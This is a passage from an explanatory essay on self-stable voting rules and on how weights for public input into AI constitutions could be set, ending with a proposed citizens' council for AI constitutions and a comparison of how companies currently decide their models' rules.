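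Koray considers rules that treat all options alike and pick an option whenever everyone ranks it first. People rank the options without ties, and the rule must work for any finite number of options. Koray proves that such a rule is universally self-selective only if it is dictatorial, meaning it always picks the same person's favourite. A dictatorship passes because no rule could give the dictator a better result. As with Arrow's theorem, the proof doesn't assume equal weights, so adjusting the weights can't produce a rule that passes without a dictator.

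The test is extremely demanding, though, because a rule has to defeat every conceivable rival, including absurd ones nobody would propose. *Self-selective social choice functions* examines what happens if a constitution excludes inefficient rules beforehand, but somebody would still have to write that constitution. Koray also assumes that people know what each rule would pick, but neither the contributors nor a developer choosing weights for thousands of future prompts knows this.

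### Rules that would survive a vote

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, allow for an uncertain future and ask only that a rule not lose to a rival. They consider a group of $n$ people who will vote on whether to change something. A rule is a number $s$, the votes needed for change. Each person $i$ has a known probability $p_i$ of favouring the change, independently of the others, and gets a utility of 1 if their side wins and 0 if it loses. $U_i(s)$ is that person's expected utility under rule $s$. The rule is self-stable if, for every other rule $s'$,

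$$\#\{i : U_i(s') > U_i(s)\} < s$$

In words, the people who would prefer any particular replacement are too few to adopt it under the existing rule.

If everyone has the same $p$ and the group has an odd number of members, simple majority is the only self-stable rule. This is true even if everyone is very likely to oppose change, because each person is still more likely than not to be in the larger camp. When people differ, there may be no self-stable rule at all. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five voters:

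| Voters | Chance of favouring change | Preferred number of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3/8 | 3 |
| 5 | 3/16 | 4 |

If changing the rule takes three votes, the first three voters can lower the threshold to two. But when two votes are enough, voters 4 and 5 can raise it back to three. If the threshold is four, the first four voters will lower it, and nobody wants a threshold of one or five. The group could go on changing its rule forever.

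The stakes in this example are very uneven. Lowering the threshold from three to two raises each of the first three voters' chance of getting their way by only 0.2 percentage points, from 67.8 to 68.0 per cent. It lowers voter 4's chance by about 11 points and voter 5's by about 25. If votes were weighted by stake, the threshold would stay at three.

Barbera and Jackson's main remedy is to have a separate rule for changing the rules. If ordinary decisions need a simple majority and changing that rule needs unanimity, the arrangement is always self-stable, because at least one person won't want to raise the threshold and at least one won't want to lower it. Requiring two thirds isn't always enough. In one of their examples, 11 of 16 people, just over two thirds, want to lower the threshold below a simple majority. A strict rule that is easy to amend is also unstable. California used to require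 a two-thirds vote for school bonds, but a simple majority could change that requirement, and in 2000 voters lowered it to 55 per cent with 53.4 per cent in favour.

All these results assume that everyone has an equal vote. Azrieli and Kim (2016) extend the analysis to unequal weights in *On the self-(in)stability of weighted majority rules* and find that only a few rules of a very particular form are self-stable. Most weighted schemes would therefore be open to challenge under their own rules in some groups.

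Stability also doesn't make a rule legitimate. Barbera and Jackson say they want to explain which constitutions last, not which are better. A dictatorship is stable by this standard if only the dictator's vote can end it, and so is a company's control over its own AI rules.

### Ways to stop the regress

One proposal is to choose weights behind a veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be. A contributor who didn't know their own age or profession would have no selfish reason to favour young people or experts.

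People behind the veil might choose unequal votes. In the earlier example of five people with unequal stakes, the total gain was 3 under simple majority and 4 with votes weighted by stake, so someone with an equal chance of being any of the five can expect to gain 0.6 under simple majority and 0.8 under stake weights. Rawls rejected this use of probabilities and thought people behind the veil would focus on the worst off. The choice of weights depends on how people behind the veil reason and on who is allowed behind it, which is Baum's question of standing.

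How much the veil hides also matters. *Minimal Stable Voting Rules* (2025) assumes that people behind the veil want power, because they don't yet know what they will want to do with it. It then examines whether any smallest winning group could replace the rule with one its members prefer. Suppose three people decide by majority and each wants a larger share of the power. Any two of them can exclude the third and require each other's agreement, which raises the pair's shares from a third to a half each. A veil that hides people's opinions but not their seats won't prevent this. Barbera and Jackson also note that a rule chosen behind a veil is only a starting point, and will survive only if it is self-stable once people know their positions.

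Unanimous agreement at the founding stops the regress more cleanly, because nobody's weight matters if everyone has a veto. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave full consent a central place in their 1962 book on constitutions. The drawback is that anyone who gains from the existing arrangement can block every alternative, and for AI the existing arrangement is that companies decide.

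Near-unanimity is more practical, and it works best when support is high in every group. OpenAI reports that one of its funded teams produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that each had over 72 per cent support among Democrats, independents and Republicans. No set of weights for the three parties could turn that support into a minority. Likewise, if a large majority of every group approved a set of weights, it would have majority support however the groups' votes were weighted. Most participants at 412 Food Rescue agreed that the staff should have the most weight, but people who agree on the order can still disagree on the numbers, which can decide a close Borda vote.

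A randomly chosen council could also set the weights. Everyone would have the same chance of a seat, and the members could discuss whether experts or affected groups should count for more. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* proposes settling questions of this kind democratically, for example through a deliberative council with expert advisers, so that developers can't override public input with technical arguments. The weights might differ at each stage of development. For example, the public might have strong opinions on a model's environmental effects but no useful ones on the details of its architecture.

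A council doesn't escape the regress, because someone must define the population it is drawn from and its members need a voting rule. That rule would almost certainly be one member, one vote, so the process would start from equality even if it ended with unequal weights. This order seems right, because people who receive a low weight can at least be told that they had the same chance as anyone else of being on the council that set it.

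Another option is to use equal weights unless there is an agreed reason to depart from them, and publish how the result would change under other weights. Suppose 800 older and 200 younger raters choose between two replies. Among the older raters 60 per cent prefer the first reply, and among the younger ones 30 per cent do. With equal weights the first reply wins by 540 to 460. If each younger rater has a weight of $w$, it wins as long as

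$$480 + 60w > 320 + 140w$$

which means that $w$ must be below 2. The developer can then report that the result holds unless a younger rater counts more than twice as much as an older one. People who favour a weight of 1.5 for the young have nothing to argue about on this prompt. If the turning point had been 1.1, the choice of weight would deserve real debate.

*One person, one weight* gives some support for equal weights as a default, even when competence is what matters. In its simulations of large groups with varying levels of skill, the best weights were almost always equal or close to it, and nearly always led to the same choice as a simple majority. This result depends on how skill is distributed in the simulations. It doesn't justify equal weights for a small panel of physicians and laypeople judging the dose of a medicine.

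A developer that publishes its tests could still try ten sets of weights and adopt the one whose result it likes, or test for age and leave out religion. Fixing the default weights and the list of tests before collecting any judgments would prevent most of this. Repeating the survey would also help, because several of OpenAI's grant teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next.

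### A citizens' council for AI constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a detailed version of the randomly chosen council for the United States. A People's AI Constitution Council would have 100 members, chosen at random to represent the country, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would select three constitutions for AI models but wouldn't write any. AI developers and research organisations could submit constitutions, as could members of the public who gathered at least 100,000 signatures. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would analyse the submissions and test models trained on them.

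A developer that wanted federal contracts requiring a constitution would have to train its model on one of the three. Others could ignore them, though Frazier expects few to give up such lucrative business. This would give the council more power than a survey has, without imposing a new legal duty on every developer. The council might also influence models that the government doesn't buy, because large companies may prefer a single standard.

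The members would have equal votes, but other people would have a lot of influence. Government and industry experts would compile the training materials, and the developers would write many of the candidates. Each developer could also choose any of the three constitutions. If the council chose two strict constitutions and one lenient one, every developer could adopt the lenient one, and the other two would have no effect.

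The council's voting rule would matter too. Suppose 60 members prefer constitutions that stress users' freedom and 40 prefer cautious ones. If everyone votes for three candidates and the top three win, the larger group can choose all three. A proportional method would give the smaller group one of the three. Very small groups might have no member to argue for them. If all 100 members were drawn purely at random, a group making up 1 per cent of the population would have a 37 per cent chance of having no member. Quotas could guarantee it a seat, but would then give its members a more than equal chance of being selected, or at least require somebody to decide which groups get quotas.

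### Who decides now

The companies currently make the final decisions. Frazier observes that no formal democratic oversight shaped Claude's constitution or its equivalents at other leading developers.

| Company | Document | Outside input | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's constitution, January 2026 | More than a dozen reviewers | The company |
| Microsoft | Humanist AI code of conduct, September 2026 | None reported | The company |
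| OpenAI | Model Spec, revised repeatedly | Feedback forms and a survey of about 1,000 people | A group from across the company |

Anthropic has been open that its constitution isn't one in the legal sense, which would flow from the governed, according to the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, a reviewer of the document quoted in the Harvard Gazette. Microsoft and Anthropic also each took their own position on whether the AI itself might have interests that count. Microsoft rejects welfare or legal personhood for AI in its code, while Anthropic calls itself deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status in its constitution.

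*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) provides a scale for comparing such arrangements. At level 0 the company decides alone. At level 1 a democratic process informs the decision, but the company chooses the subject and interprets the results. At level 2 the process's decision takes effect unless the company vetoes it under criteria set in advance. At level 3 the company has no veto, and at level 4 it commits to starting such processes automatically when certain conditions are met. At level 5 democratic bodies also decide when and how to use these processes, which would include setting the weights.

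OpenAI's survey fits level 1 because the company chose the prompts and the participants, and decided afterwards which popular requests to refuse. Expert review like Anthropic's is closer to level 0 because the reviewers didn't represent the public. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment, which produced the constitution used to score the sortition models, was more democratic. Ovadya and colleagues note that one clause from that constitution was used to train a deployed model.

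Moving up the scale isn't always an improvement. Ovadya and colleagues warn against making a process binding if it is easy to manipulate or its participants are uninformed or unrepresentative. But a company could reach level 2 for a single subject, such as political persuasion, while keeping control of everything else. It would have to publish the weights and its grounds for a veto before the survey began, so that people whose preferences it rejected could check whether it had followed what it had published.
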